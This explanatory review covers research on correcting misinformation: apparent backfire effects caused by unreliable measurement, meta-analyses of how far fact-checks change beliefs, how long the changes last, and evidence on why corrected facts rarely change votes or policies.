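### How a survey can produce a backfire by itself

Some apparent backfires may result from unreliable measurement. People often give different answers when asked the same question twice, even if nothing has happened to change their minds. A question's test–retest reliability $r$ is the correlation between first and second answers. When $r$ is low, extreme first answers tend to be followed by much less extreme ones, an effect called regression to the mean.

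Suppose that people rate a false claim from 0 to 10, and that without a correction the average is 5 both times, with the same spread. In a simple model, people who first answered $x$ will on average answer

$$5 + r(x - 5)$$

the second time. Now take the people who began at 1, meaning that they hardly believed the claim, and suppose that a correction lowers everyone's second answer by one point.

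| Reliability of the question | First answer | Second answer, no correction | Second answer, after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

With the unreliable question, this group's average would have risen from 1 to 3.4 without the correction. With the correction, it rises only to 2.4, but the correction still seems to have backfired because the average went up. A researcher can find out that it worked only by also questioning a control group twice. Swire-Thompson and colleagues made the same point in their 2020 review, using simulated data with these two levels of reliability.

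Regression to the mean cannot explain the Iraq result, because Nyhan and Reifler asked each student only once and compared randomly assigned groups. In that design, an unreliable question adds random noise, which distorts results most in small subgroups. If a correction has no effect, and each of ten independent subgroups has a 2.5 percent chance of showing a significant backfire by luck, there is a 22 percent chance that at least one will show a backfire.

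The 2020 review found that 81 percent of reported backfires came from studies that measured belief with a single question. Backfires appeared in 37 percent of single-question measures but in only 8 percent of multi-question measures, which are usually more reliable.

Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) then tested the explanation directly in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 people, participants rated 21 false claims and rated them again three weeks later. Only some saw a correction after their first rating. In the first experiment, 24 percent of people raised their rating of a claim by at least two points without a correction, compared with about 13 percent after one. No claim in either experiment had a significantly higher rate of such increases among people who saw the correction.

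The backfire rate after a correction varied greatly between claims and was highest for those that people in the control group had rated least consistently. The correlations between this consistency, or reliability, and backfire were -0.61 and -0.73. Contrary to the worldview theory, claims that people considered important were no more likely to backfire. One of the claims that came closest to a group-level backfire was that Marmite, a British yeast spread, is made mostly of meat, which is unlikely to have mattered to many Americans' identity.

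A well-written question can still have low reliability. Many people have no settled opinion about Marmite, and their answers may vary for that reason.

### What remains of the backfire effect

Real backfires may still occur on particular topics. Researchers have reported them among Republicans who read about climate change, and among politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin who read a correction of the "death panel" myth about health care reform. But worldview backfires have appeared almost only in subgroups, which differ from study to study. Porter suggested to Poynter that the Iraq war might have been an unusual or even unique case, because it aroused such intense feeling for so long.

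A strangely worded correction might also mislead people. If a menu states that the soup contains no glass, diners may wonder why anyone needed to say so. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* offers this sort of explanation for an earlier backfire among undergraduates who read corrections of claims they had not seen. The researchers did not test it by varying how odd the wording was.

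These exceptions are too uncertain to justify withholding corrections in general. *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Cook and BaerbelW, 2020) advises communicators not to avoid debunking for fear of a backfire.

People may resent being corrected even when their beliefs become more accurate. Nyhan notes that some accept a fact while expressing distrust of the information. In an experiment by Khanna and Sood, which Nyhan and colleagues describe, people who were paid for correct answers gave more correct answers but considered the study less fair. A fact-checker who hears only the complaints could mistake them for evidence that the correction backfired.

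## How much do fact-checks change beliefs, for how long, and for whom?

Fact-checks usually make people's beliefs more accurate and rarely backfire, but the improvement is modest and much of it fades within weeks. Outside experiments, most people who read a false claim never see the correction, so even a persuasive fact-check changes few minds.

### The size of the effect

*Fact-Checking* (Walter, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) combined 30 results on political misinformation from experiments with 20,963 participants. On average, fact-checks moved beliefs towards the facts by 0.29 standard deviations. They worked less well when they graded claims on a "truth scale" (with verdicts such as "half true"), refuted only part of a claim, or checked election campaign statements. The effect became negligible as experiments more closely resembled how people encounter fact-checks in real life.

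In *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, Porter and Wood (2021) tested 22 fact-checks at the same time in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Reading a false claim raised belief in it by less than 0.07 points on a five-point scale, while a fact-check lowered belief by at least 0.59 points. The effects varied little between countries.

*Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2022) reports eight experiments with about 17,600 people during the last two months of the 2020 US election campaign. Participants saw false claims that were spreading online at the time, in their original form, and some then read a fact-check by PolitiFact. On a scale from 0 (certain the claim is false) to 100 (certain it is true), the claims raised belief by an average of 4.3 points and the fact-checks lowered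 it by an average of 10.5.

Conspiracy theories seem harder to shift. In *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, Lukasz Stasielowicz combined 273 effect sizes from 56 samples totalling 27,996 participants and found an average effect of 0.16 across very varied interventions. Dolan (2026) reports in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* that checking specific dates, quotations and numbers worked better than ridicule or general lessons in scepticism. Interventions that followed several such recommendations might achieve effects above 0.3. But 82 percent of the studies had a high risk of bias, largely because participants could often guess what the researchers hoped to find.

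For science, one meta-analysis seemed to find no effect at all. In 2023 Chan and Albarracín combined 205 effect sizes from 60,861 participants, on topics such as vaccines and climate change. Their overall estimate was 0.19, with a confidence interval from -0.06 to 0.43. After they corrected errors in their coding, the data contained 245 effect sizes and the estimate fell to 0.11 (-0.04 to 0.26). However, neither figure measures the effect of a correction in the usual sense. Their separate estimate of that effect is 0.39, which is the one in this table:

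| Source | False claims about | Average effect of a correction | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter and colleagues | Politics | 0.29 standard deviations | The average person who saw a correction was more accurate than about 61 percent of those who did not |
| Porter and Wood | 22 claims in four countries | At least 0.59 points on a five-point scale | About 15 percent of the distance between the ends of the scale |
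| Coppock and colleagues | The 2020 US election | 10.5 points on a 100-point scale | About a tenth of the scale |
| Chan and Albarracín | Science | 0.39 standard deviations | More accurate than about 65 percent |
| Stasielowicz | Conspiracies | 0.16 standard deviations | More accurate than about 56 percent |

The percentages assume that beliefs follow a bell curve.

### The dispute over science misinformation

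Chan and Albarracín concluded in 2023 that "attempts to debunk science-relevant misinformation were, on average, not successful". They reached this result by combining two different comparisons.

In a hypothetical study, three groups rate their belief in a false claim from 0 to 100. People who never saw the claim average 20, people who saw only the claim average 60, and people who saw both the claim and a correction average 40. Chan and Albarracín call the 20-point drop from 60 to 40 the correction effect, and the 20 points of belief that remain above the level of people who never saw the claim misinformation persistence. They gave persistence a negative sign and pooled it with the correction effect. In this example the pooled result is zero, even though the correction reduced belief.

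More generally, let $c$ be the average belief of people who saw nothing, $m$ of those who saw only the misinformation, and $k$ of those who also saw a correction. The simple average of the two effects is

$$\frac{(m-k)-(k-c)}{2} = \frac{m+c}{2}-k$$

A "debunking effect" of zero means that corrections undid half of the misinformation's effect on beliefs, leaving the corrected group halfway between the group that saw only the misinformation and the group that saw none.

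Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, compares this to taking a dieter who wanted to lose ten pounds and lost five, averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost, and wrongly concluding that the diet had failed. When Simmons analysed the two kinds of result separately, he found a correction effect of 0.48 and persistence of 0.39. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, made the same objection in the journal that had published the meta-analysis.

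Chan and Albarracín give separate estimates of 0.39 for correction (0.28 to 0.50) and 0.34 for the persistence of misinformation (0.12 to 0.55). These suggest that corrections undid about 53 percent of the misinformation's effect (0.39 divided by the sum of the two estimates). This figure is rough because only 28 percent of the experiments measured both effects.

Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, answered that they had never suggested corrections had no effect. By "debunking" they meant eliminating a false belief, not just weakening it. They mainly wanted to learn what makes corrections work better or worse, and pooling let them use every experiment. They also argued that pooling reduced publication bias. Experiments where corrections failed seem to be missing from the literature, as do experiments where little misinformation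 persisted. These gaps are a good reason to suspect that both separate estimates are too high, but a weaker reason to combine them, because opposite biases can cancel out in an average even though both are still present in the data.

Butler and colleagues also found that 18 of 52 later papers had misread the result as evidence that corrections do little or nothing for science misinformation, while Chan and Albarracín accepted only six. They excused several others because those papers had said that "debunking" was ineffective, which was true in Chan and Albarracín's technical sense of the word. But few readers would know that sense, and when the article came out, Chan herself said that people believed the misinformation as much after a debunking as before it.

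The two sides now largely agree that corrections reduce belief in scientific falsehoods but rarely eliminate it. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, appeared two weeks after the exchange. Its co-authors included Albarracín and one of the critics, Briony Swire-Thompson. The combined estimate also depends on the method used. In *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, Hu, Lu and Yang (2025) reproduced the main result from the original data and code, but it became statistically significant under some other methods.

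The choice of comparison matters in other studies too. In the 2020 election experiments, people who saw a false claim and its fact-check ended up about 6 points more accurate than people who had seen neither. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017), an earlier meta-analysis of 52 results, found the opposite. Corrections had very large effects (1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations), but corrected people still did 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations worse than people who had never seen the misinformation. One likely reason is that a laboratory story that is new to everyone can mislead people badly, whereas many people have already heard, and partly believe, a claim that is spreading in an election.

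### The continued influence effect

A false claim can still shape a person's reasoning after they have accepted its correction, which is called the continued influence effect. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* describes its effects on memory, inferences and decisions. Suppose journalists blame a warehouse fire on paint stored in a cupboard, then later report that the cupboard was empty. A reader may remember the correction yet still mention the paint when asked why there was so much smoke.

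One explanation is that readers build a mental model of what happened. If a correction removes the paint from the account of a fire, the fire no longer has a cause, and readers may prefer a complete story that is partly false to a true one with a gap. A correction therefore tends to work better when it offers another cause, such as arson. But *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* reports that this seldom eliminates the false claim's influence. Another explanation is that the false claim still comes to mind after people learn it is false.

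Chan, Jones and colleagues found that misinformation persisted more, and corrections were less effective, when people had thought of their own reasons to believe it. For example, a reader who has explained to a friend why paint must have caught fire has to give up that explanation as well as the claim about the paint.

### Differences between people

Political loyalty has some effect on how people respond to fact-checks, but partisans do not always resist corrections that go against their side. Walter and colleagues found that fact-checks were much less effective at changing people's minds than at strengthening what they already thought. In the experiments by Coppock and colleagues, however, fact-checks made both Democrats and Republicans more accurate. Corrections of claims that suited Republicans moved both parties about equally, while corrections of claims that suited Democrats moved Democrats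 further than Republicans. The second result is hard to explain if partisans simply resist unwelcome facts.

Coppock and colleagues suggest two reasons for this difference. False claims that suited Republicans seem to have circulated more widely, so Republicans may have seen them before and held them more firmly. Democrats may also have trusted PolitiFact more. The experiments did not vary prior exposure to the claims or trust in PolitiFact.

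The effect of fact-checks also varied with people's personalities and thinking styles, while the false claims affected everyone about equally. Differences in attention may explain this, since some people spent longer reading than others and a fact-check takes more effort to read than a false headline.

Chan and Albarracín found that corrections of misinformation about science worked better when they were detailed and the subject was not politically polarized. For conspiracy theories, Dolan reports larger effects among students, younger people and those who started with moderate or strong conspiracy beliefs. Samples with fewer college graduates also seemed to change more. These comparisons are between studies that differed in many other ways, so they are little help in predicting how any particular person will respond.

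### How long the effect lasts

Porter and Wood questioned people again about two weeks later in three of their four countries. They could still detect an effect for 11 of 17 claims, and about 40 percent of the original improvement remained. *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* describes similar experiments from the summer of 2021, in countries including Brazil and Indonesia. Coppock and colleagues estimate that 39 percent of the effect in those experiments lasted two weeks. They also cite a study of COVID-19 corrections in the United States and Great Britain in which the effects did not last.

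The effects of the fact-checks faded faster than the researchers first reported. The original article said that 66 percent of the effect remained after a week and 50 percent after more than two weeks. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* lowers these figures to 49 and 34 percent, partly because the original code had analysed answers from the wrong round of the survey. The interval around the 34 percent estimate runs from slightly below zero to 76 percent, so the effect may have vanished by then or may have mostly survived. Of the six claims that the researchers followed for that long, only one still showed a clear effect.

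Corrections fade partly because people forget them. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* found that corrections lasted longest when they showed the false headline together with the true one, largely because this helped people recognize later that they had seen a correction. In an experiment that varied the delay, *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) found that simple prompts to recall a correction made its effect last significantly longer.

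In politics, people may also keep hearing the false claim. For years, some opponents of Barack Obama said that he was born outside the United States, which would have made him ineligible to be president. In April 2011 he released his full birth certificate from Hawaii, a very direct correction. Nyhan reports that the share of people who believed he was born in the United States rose immediately but was back at its earlier level by 2012.

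Nyhan attributes such rebounds to both forgetting and cues from political elites, the politicians and prominent commentators from whom supporters learn what their side believes. A voter may see one news report about the birth certificate and then hear doubts about it for months from politicians they trust. The polls cannot separate the two causes because they had no comparison group that heard the news but not the doubts. If the cues matter as much as Nyhan thinks, persuading politicians to stop repeating a falsehood would do more than another fact-check. He recommends focusing on the politicians and media who supply the claims.

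### The arithmetic of reach

In an experiment, everyone in the treatment group sees the correction. Outside experiments few people do, as with the 3 percent of readers who saw the fact-check of an untrustworthy article before the 2016 US election. The average change in an article's whole audience is roughly

$$\text{share who see the correction} \times \text{effect on each} \times \text{share that lasts}$$

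Suppose a false article raises its readers' belief in a false claim by 4.3 points out of 100, as in the election experiments. If 3 percent of those readers then read a fact-check that lowers their belief by 10.5 points, the average belief among all the article's readers falls by $0.03 \times 10.5$, or about 0.3 points. This reverses only about 7 percent of the article's effect. If half of the fact-check's effect fades in a week, the average improvement is then about 0.15 points.

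Making the fact-check twice as persuasive would raise the initial improvement to 0.6 points. Getting 30 percent of the audience to read it would raise the improvement to about 3 points, with no change in persuasiveness. Reach also has far more room to grow, in principle more than thirtyfold. The calculation assumes that people who choose to read a fact-check respond like people whom researchers ask to read one, and that nobody passes the correction on.

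Page views suggest that few Americans read even popular fact-checks. Coppock and colleagues chose fact-checks that were popular on PolitiFact's website. Those about claims that suited Republicans averaged 139,000 page views in eight weeks, or at most one view for every 1,800 American adults. Those about claims that suited Democrats averaged 45,000. Page views miss people who saw the verdict elsewhere, for instance in a label on Facebook.

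Such labels avoid part of the problem because they appear beside the false claim. *Fact-checking works* (2024), a defence of fact-checking by the Spanish fact-checking organization Maldita.es, cites a figure from Meta, the owner of Facebook. When European users tried to share a post and saw a warning that fact-checkers considered it false, 37 percent decided not to share it. Some of them might have changed their minds without the warning, and a person who decides not to share a claim may still believe it.

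### Is false news too rare to matter?

Some researchers doubt that correcting false news can achieve much, because most people see very little of it. Nyhan reports that before the 2016 election, untrustworthy websites made up about 20 percent of the news diet of Americans with the most conservative reading habits, and a very small share for everyone else. Reading such articles may do little beyond making people believe their claims, as the title of a 2020 study by Guess, Lockett and colleagues suggests (*"Fake news" may have limited effects beyond increasing beliefs in false claims*).

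People are fairly good at recognizing false news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled results from 67 experimental articles, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. They recognized false news more reliably than true news, so they mistakenly doubted true news more often than they believed false news. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more to gain from helping people accept true news than from further reducing their belief in false news.

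The argument is stronger when false news is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person reads 100 news items, two of them false, and believes 30 percent of the false items and 60 percent of the true ones. On average, they would wrongly believe 0.6 items and wrongly doubt about 39. A campaign that halved belief in false news would prevent 0.3 mistakes, while one that raised belief in true news by one percentage point would prevent about one. A campaign that made people slightly more suspicious of all news could easily do more harm than good.

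But some mistakes matter more than others, and counting them gives each the same weight. Wrongly believing that a vaccine is dangerous may matter more than doubting a dozen accurate reports about the weather. Averages also hide how concentrated false news is among a small, politically active group. The researchers who measured visits to untrustworthy websites in 2016 warned that such groups can make dubious claims widely visible online, according to PsyPost's *Study sheds light on exposure to fake news*. Someone who has never visited one of these websites may hear its claims from a relative or see them in a Facebook group.

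Counting website visits also leaves out false claims that politicians make in speeches and interviews and that ordinary news organizations then repeat. Many false beliefs are far more common than people's reading of false news would suggest. In a 2018 poll that Nyhan cites, 66 percent of Democrats agreed with the unsupported claim that Russia had tampered with vote tallies in the 2016 election. In 2015, Obama's seventh year as president, 29 percent of Americans said he was a Muslim, and only 39 percent correctly identified him as a Christian. Untrustworthy websites can hardly have produced all of these errors, so correcting their articles would leave many in place. Some people may have picked up the claims from politicians or friends, and others may have guessed when a pollster asked.

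## Why do corrected beliefs so often leave opinions, votes and policies unchanged?

A voter can accept a correction, remember it and still vote the same way. In the lead pipes example, this is a failure at the fifth or sixth step, where knowledge of the water has to change the voter's opinion about the pipes and then their vote. Researchers have found this many times in real elections and survey experiments, though they have also found a few cases in which information changed who won an election or what a government did.

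### The voter information trials

The strongest test is a group of six trials that Dunning and colleagues coordinated, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. In the two months before an election, each team privately gave randomly chosen voters true, nonpartisan information about their incumbent politician or party, by flyer, text message or video. Voters in Benin learned how active their representative was in the National Assembly compared with other members. Voters in Burkina Faso learned about the quality of local public services, and voters in Mexico learned about misuse of municipal money.

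Whether such information is good news depends on what a voter expected. A voter in Benin who thinks their representative does much less than others will be pleased to hear that the representative does only a little less. Most of the teams therefore asked voters what they believed, on the same scale as the information that some of them would later receive. If $P$ is the voter's earlier belief and $Q$ is the politician's reported performance, the news counted as good if $Q > P$, or if $Q = P$ and the performance was above the median. Otherwise it counted as bad. In Mexico, which had no earlier survey, the researchers used only the comparison with the median. Across the trials, the correlation between $P$ and $Q$ was only 0.05, so most voters could learn a lot from the information.

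The researchers predicted that good news would win votes for incumbents and that bad news would lose them votes. These are the results, from 24,007 observations:

| | Predicted change in the incumbent's vote | Estimated change | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | Up | +0.62 percentage points | -1.95 to 3.19 |
| Bad news | Down | +0.36 percentage points | -2.80 to 3.51 |

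Neither estimate differs clearly from zero, and the one for bad news is in the opposite direction from the one expected. The trials found no overall effect on turnout either. They would probably have detected a change if the information had altered 5 in every 100 people's choice of candidate, or 4 in every 100 people's decision whether to vote. The intervals for vote choice are still consistent with good news gaining an incumbent about three points, or bad news losing them almost as many.

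One badly run trial would not explain the null result, because the estimates were close to zero in nearly every country, even though the teams worked separately and gave voters different kinds of information. The researchers also reran the analysis in 18,886 ways, using every combination of the choices that their advance plan had left open or that they later changed. Fewer than 1 percent of these versions showed a significant effect on votes. The missing seventh trial, in India, would have needed an effect of at least 17.2 points to make the overall result for good news significant.

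The information seems to have added to voters' knowledge without changing their judgement of politicians. Dunning, Bicalho and colleagues (2019) report in *Meta-Analysis*, a longer account of the same trials, that voters learned some of what the researchers told them but did not come to think of their politicians as more or less honest or hard-working. Voters who shared a politician's party or ethnic group responded much like everyone else, so loyalty does not explain the result. How credible voters found the source did not seem to matter either.

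These trials tested a flyer or text message sent to individual voters, which is all that many campaigns by donors and charities involve. They cannot show that voters would ignore the same facts in a large public campaign. The Mexican team, which reached most households in its chosen precincts, did find an effect in the official returns. Its information raised the incumbent party's vote share, perhaps because many voters had expected worse, but the increase was smaller where the reported misuse of money was greater. The team trusted the returns more than its survey because its method for keeping survey answers secret had confused many people.

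### Accepted facts and unchanged opinions

In survey experiments, researchers can ask the same people about a fact and about the opinion it might support. Nyhan and colleagues did this in two experiments on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Trump's supporters rated the change in crime at an average of 4.17 before a fact-check and 3.31 after it, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher numbers mean a greater increase. Their opinion of Trump fell by 0.1 points on a five-point scale in one sample and 0.2 in the other, both within the margin of error. Their support may have fallen slightly, but by much less than their belief about crime changed.

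In the experiment on the presidential debate, the researchers questioned participants again five days later. Trump supporters who had seen the fact-check about jobs were somewhat less likely than his other supporters to say that he had won the debate, but about as likely to say they would vote for him.

*Facts, Alternative Facts, and Fact Checking in Times of Post-Truth Politics* (Guriev, Zhuravskaya and colleagues, 2017) reports a more troubling result from France. In March 2017, during the presidential campaign, the researchers surveyed 2,480 people in five regions where the far right was strong. One group read misleading statements about immigration by the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen. A second group read the same statements followed by official figures, a third read only the figures, and a control group read nothing. Most people who saw the official figures learned them, and they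 trusted these figures far more than Le Pen's. Yet reading her statements raised the share who intended to vote for her by 5 percentage points, whether or not the official figures followed.

The researchers suggest that any text about immigration, true or false, leads voters to give the issue more weight. Those who prefer Le Pen on immigration then become more likely to vote for her. The best evidence comes from the people who read only the official figures. On average, the figures did not reduce support for Le Pen, and among people who had overestimated unemployment among migrants, they increased it by 5 points. She may have lost some votes because people learned the truth and gained others because they were reminded of immigration.

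Le Pen's argument also persuaded some readers even when a fact-check corrected her numbers. People who read her statements were 13 percentage points more likely than the control group to say that refugees come for economic reasons, and those who also read the fact-check were still 7 points more likely to say so. They answered straight after reading, and the effect on votes was probably smaller by election day. But a fact-checker who brings up a politician's favourite subject again may help that politician even while correcting every figure.

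The longest series of such experiments is also about immigration. In one study, Americans guessed that 28 percent of the population was born abroad when the true figure was 12 percent, according to the political science site Good Authority. People who give higher estimates tend to be more hostile to immigration. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2016) describes several attempts to reduce that hostility by correcting the estimates.

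Their first results contradicted each other. In 2006, people who guessed the number and then read the true figure wanted less immigration than people who only guessed, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In 2008, people who read the true figure wanted more immigration, by slightly more than a quarter of a point. In 2010, the researchers tried both methods in two parallel surveys and found only small, inconsistent effects. Telling people the share of immigrants in their own postal district made no detectable difference either.

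Researchers ran seven experiments over 11 years. In one, people's estimates dropped by 11 points after an explicit correction, but their attitudes to immigration did not become more favourable.

### How an opinion survives a correction

One explanation for the immigration results, suggested by Hopkins and colleagues, is that people's estimates are a consequence of their attitudes rather than the cause. People who dislike immigration for other reasons may guess a high figure because it fits how they feel, so correcting the figure would not change their attitudes. The researchers' data give this some support. If the estimates caused the attitudes, the correction should have had the greatest effect on people who had overestimated most, and it did not.

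Corrections should then work better when they concern something that people hold against immigrants, and there is evidence that they do. *Does information change attitudes towards immigrants* reports that information about the size of the immigrant population is not enough to change attitudes, and that correcting false beliefs about what immigrants are like is more promising. Good Authority describes an experiment in which a broader set of facts, including how well immigrants were doing economically and learning the language, increased support for immigration.

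People may also accept a fact but change what they take it to mean. *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?* (Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave, 2026) reports that giving Americans accurate information about how much welfare Mexican immigrants use hardly changed their attitudes, and attributes this to "shifting goalposts". Someone who learns that immigrants use less welfare than they thought can keep the same opinion by deciding that even this amount is too much.

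People can also keep an opinion by shifting blame. Nyhan reports that people often accept the facts but hold someone else responsible. A government's supporters, for example, may admit that unemployment has risen but blame the previous government or the world economy. Nyhan and colleagues describe earlier research on the Iraq war in which Democrats and Republicans both kept up with events fairly accurately but disagreed about what the events meant.

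They looked for the same thing in their own experiment on crime, but found no sign that Trump supporters who accepted that crime had fallen preferred explanations such as tougher policing. Instead, supporters' average rating of the accuracy of federal crime statistics fell from 3.0 to 2.7 on a four-point scale, even though they had just revised their beliefs to fit those statistics.

People often care about a corrected fact but care more about other things. Suppose voters rate how much they prefer candidate A to candidate B, from -50 (strongly for B) to 50 (strongly for A), and their ratings are spread evenly over this range. A fact-check then shows that A misled the public, and every voter's rating falls by two points. Only those who preferred A by less than two points, about 2 percent of voters, change their vote. The trials by Dunning and colleagues would probably have missed a change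 that small.

People who keep their opinions after a correction aren't necessarily reasoning badly. A Trump supporter who cared mainly about taxes or judges could learn that Trump was wrong about crime and still sensibly prefer him to Hillary Clinton. Someone who wants less immigration to preserve a shared national culture could likewise learn that there are fewer immigrants than they thought and still sensibly hold that view. Keeping an opinion by changing one's standard whenever the facts change is harder to defend.

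People's opinions do sometimes change with their factual beliefs. Nyhan cites research in which people who became more convinced of climate change during an experiment also tended to become more supportive of action on it. He concludes that findings vary, and that researchers do not yet know which issues and settings lead people to change their opinions.

### The chance that one vote decides

A voter also has little to gain personally from working out what a fact implies. The economist Anthony Downs made this argument in 1957, and economists call the result rational ignorance, meaning that people stay uninformed because learning would take more effort than it is worth to them. Information about a used car can save its buyer a lot of money, but information about a candidate helps the voter only if that one vote decides the election.

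Take a town with 10,001 voters. Suppose that the other 10,000 are closely divided, so that the number in favour of new pipes is equally likely to be anything from 4,500 to 5,500. The last voter decides the result only if exactly 5,000 of the others are in favour, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,000. If $p$ is this chance and $B$ is what the better outcome is worth to the voter, the expected gain from switching to the right side is

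$$p \times B$$

In *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, Caplan gives the example of a voter who studies for an hour and, as a result, picks a candidate whose policies are $100 better for that voter. In a town where one vote has a 1-in-1,000 chance of deciding the election, that hour of study is worth 10 cents to the voter.

A single vote is very unlikely to decide a national election. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) used state polls to estimate the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 US presidential election. They multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be necessary for victory by the chance that the state's vote would be tied in that case. They estimated a chance of 1 in 60 million for the average American and about 1 in 10 million for voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado.

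| Election | Chance of deciding it | Expected gain to the voter | Expected gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town of 10,001 voters | 1 in 1,000 | 10 cents | $1,000 |
| US president, closest states | 1 in 10 million | 0.001 cents | $3,000 |
| US president, average voter | 1 in 60 million | 0.0002 cents | $500 |

The last two columns assume that the better outcome is worth $100 to each person affected, either the voters in the town or about 300 million Americans. For an average American who values an hour at $20, the better president would have to be worth $1.2 billion to them personally for an hour's reading to be worth the time.

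The calculation is very different for voters who care about other people. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) quotes a short proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that, in most elections whose result is not a foregone conclusion, the chance of one vote deciding the result cannot be much lower than 1 in the number of voters. A bigger electorate makes each vote less likely to decide the result but increases the number of people who benefit, so the expected gain to society stays large. Caplan agrees that most people vote for what they think is best for society. For such voters, learning about politics may be well worth the time.

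The obvious objection to Downs's theory is that many people do inform themselves. Caplan accepts that the theory is not literally true, since everyone knows something about politics. He cites figures from the 1990s showing that 94 percent of American adults knew the length of a president's term, but only 46 percent could name their member of Congress and 30 percent knew how long House members serve.

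People may follow politics because they enjoy it or like to argue. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, discussing Caplan's book *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, suggests that these motives encourage people to judge what they learn in a biased way. A football fan can know every player's record and still believe that the referees are against the team. Such bias would help explain why well-informed people are often firm partisans, though it does not show that the information made them partisan.

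Caplan thinks ignorance explains too little. Someone who knows nothing about trade or immigration should have no firm view, yet many people are confident and become angry when contradicted. His alternative, which he calls rational irrationality, is that some beliefs are pleasant to hold and people indulge in them more when being wrong does them little harm. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, he compares two mistakes. Underestimating the harm of heavy drinking can ruin a person's life, but underestimating the benefits of immigration will probably change little in that person's life and does harm only when millions of people vote on the same mistake.

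His main evidence is a 1996 survey that put the same questions to economists and the public. For example, 47 percent of the public called "too many immigrants" a major reason why the economy was not doing better, while 80 percent of economists said it was no reason at all. Differences in income, job security and politics did not explain the gap. The survey is good evidence that the public disagrees with economists, but it is weaker evidence about why, because a voter who has never heard the economic case for immigration may simply be mistaken.

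The experiments on corrections also only partly fit Caplan's theory. If people cling to false beliefs because those beliefs are pleasant and do them little harm, they should resist correction, but most readily give up the false figure. Perhaps they enjoy the opinion and never cared about the figure.

Rational ignorance also does not fully explain the results of the voter information trials. The researchers gave voters the facts, so the effort of finding them cannot explain why votes stayed the same. Voters still had to work out what the facts implied about the incumbent, though, and they had little reason to make that effort when one vote was so unlikely to decide the election.

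### Information that changed decisions

A mayor who learns that a policy works can act on that knowledge directly, unlike a voter, whose vote matters only if the election would otherwise be tied. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested whether mayors do so, at a convention of newly elected mayors in Brazil. The researchers invited a random group, drawn from 1,818 mayors, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes and the experiments showing that these letters increase payment. About 38 percent of the invited mayors came.

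Fifteen to 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality used such letters. In the control group 32 percent did, and attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. Most invited mayors did not attend, so an invitation raised it by about 4 points on average. Mayors who could not run again were as likely to adopt the letters as those who could, so a wish to impress voters does not seem to explain the result.

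In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn the results of studies on early childhood programmes. On average they moved their beliefs towards the results, whether or not the news was good, although about a quarter did not change their beliefs at all.

The letters were an easy case because they were cheap and simple, a third of municipalities already used them, and an organization the mayors trusted ran the session. The session may also have worked partly by reminding mayors that the letters existed. The Danish politicians who misread figures on private schools had power too, but their parties had long disagreed on the question they were judging. Power to act on a fact probably helps most when nobody has a strong reason to oppose what the fact implies.

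Information has also changed votes. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by public lottery had spent federal money. It put a summary of each audit online and sent it to the media. Ferraz and Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could run for re-election in October 2004. Because the lottery decided when each audit took place, they could compare mayors whose audits came out before the election with equally corrupt mayors whose audits came out afterwards.

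Averaged over all mayors, publishing the audit report before the election had no significant effect on the chance of re-election. But it reduced that chance by 7 percentage points when auditors had found two violations linked to corruption, and by almost 14 when they had found three. Voters seem to have expected a certain amount of corruption and punished only mayors who exceeded it.

Local radio made a large difference. In towns with one station, a report of two violations lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by 11 points, while a report of no corruption raised it by 17 points. The lottery did not decide which towns had radio stations, so towns with stations might have differed in other ways, but the result held when Ferraz and Finan controlled for education, population and political competition.

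One of the voter information trials also tested information about irregularities in Brazilian mayors' accounts, but it had no significant effect on votes. The trial informed individuals privately, while the audit reports went to whole towns at once and rival candidates then campaigned on them. In the small city of Viçosa, where auditors had found a lot of corruption, the challenger publicized the report with pamphlets and a large television screen in the town centre, and the mayor lost by 200 votes. Voters there did not have to work out alone what the audit meant, and could expect their neighbours to have heard about it too.

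The two Brazilian studies differ in other ways, such as how serious the findings were, so comparing them cannot prove that publicity was decisive. Dunning and colleagues tested publicity more directly, because three of their teams also gave some voters the information in a public setting. In the pooled results from these public settings, good news had a large effect on votes, though most of it came from one of the three trials, and bad news had no effect. In Benin, information about representatives also worked better when the researchers explained why legislative work matters and helped voters coordinate across villages.

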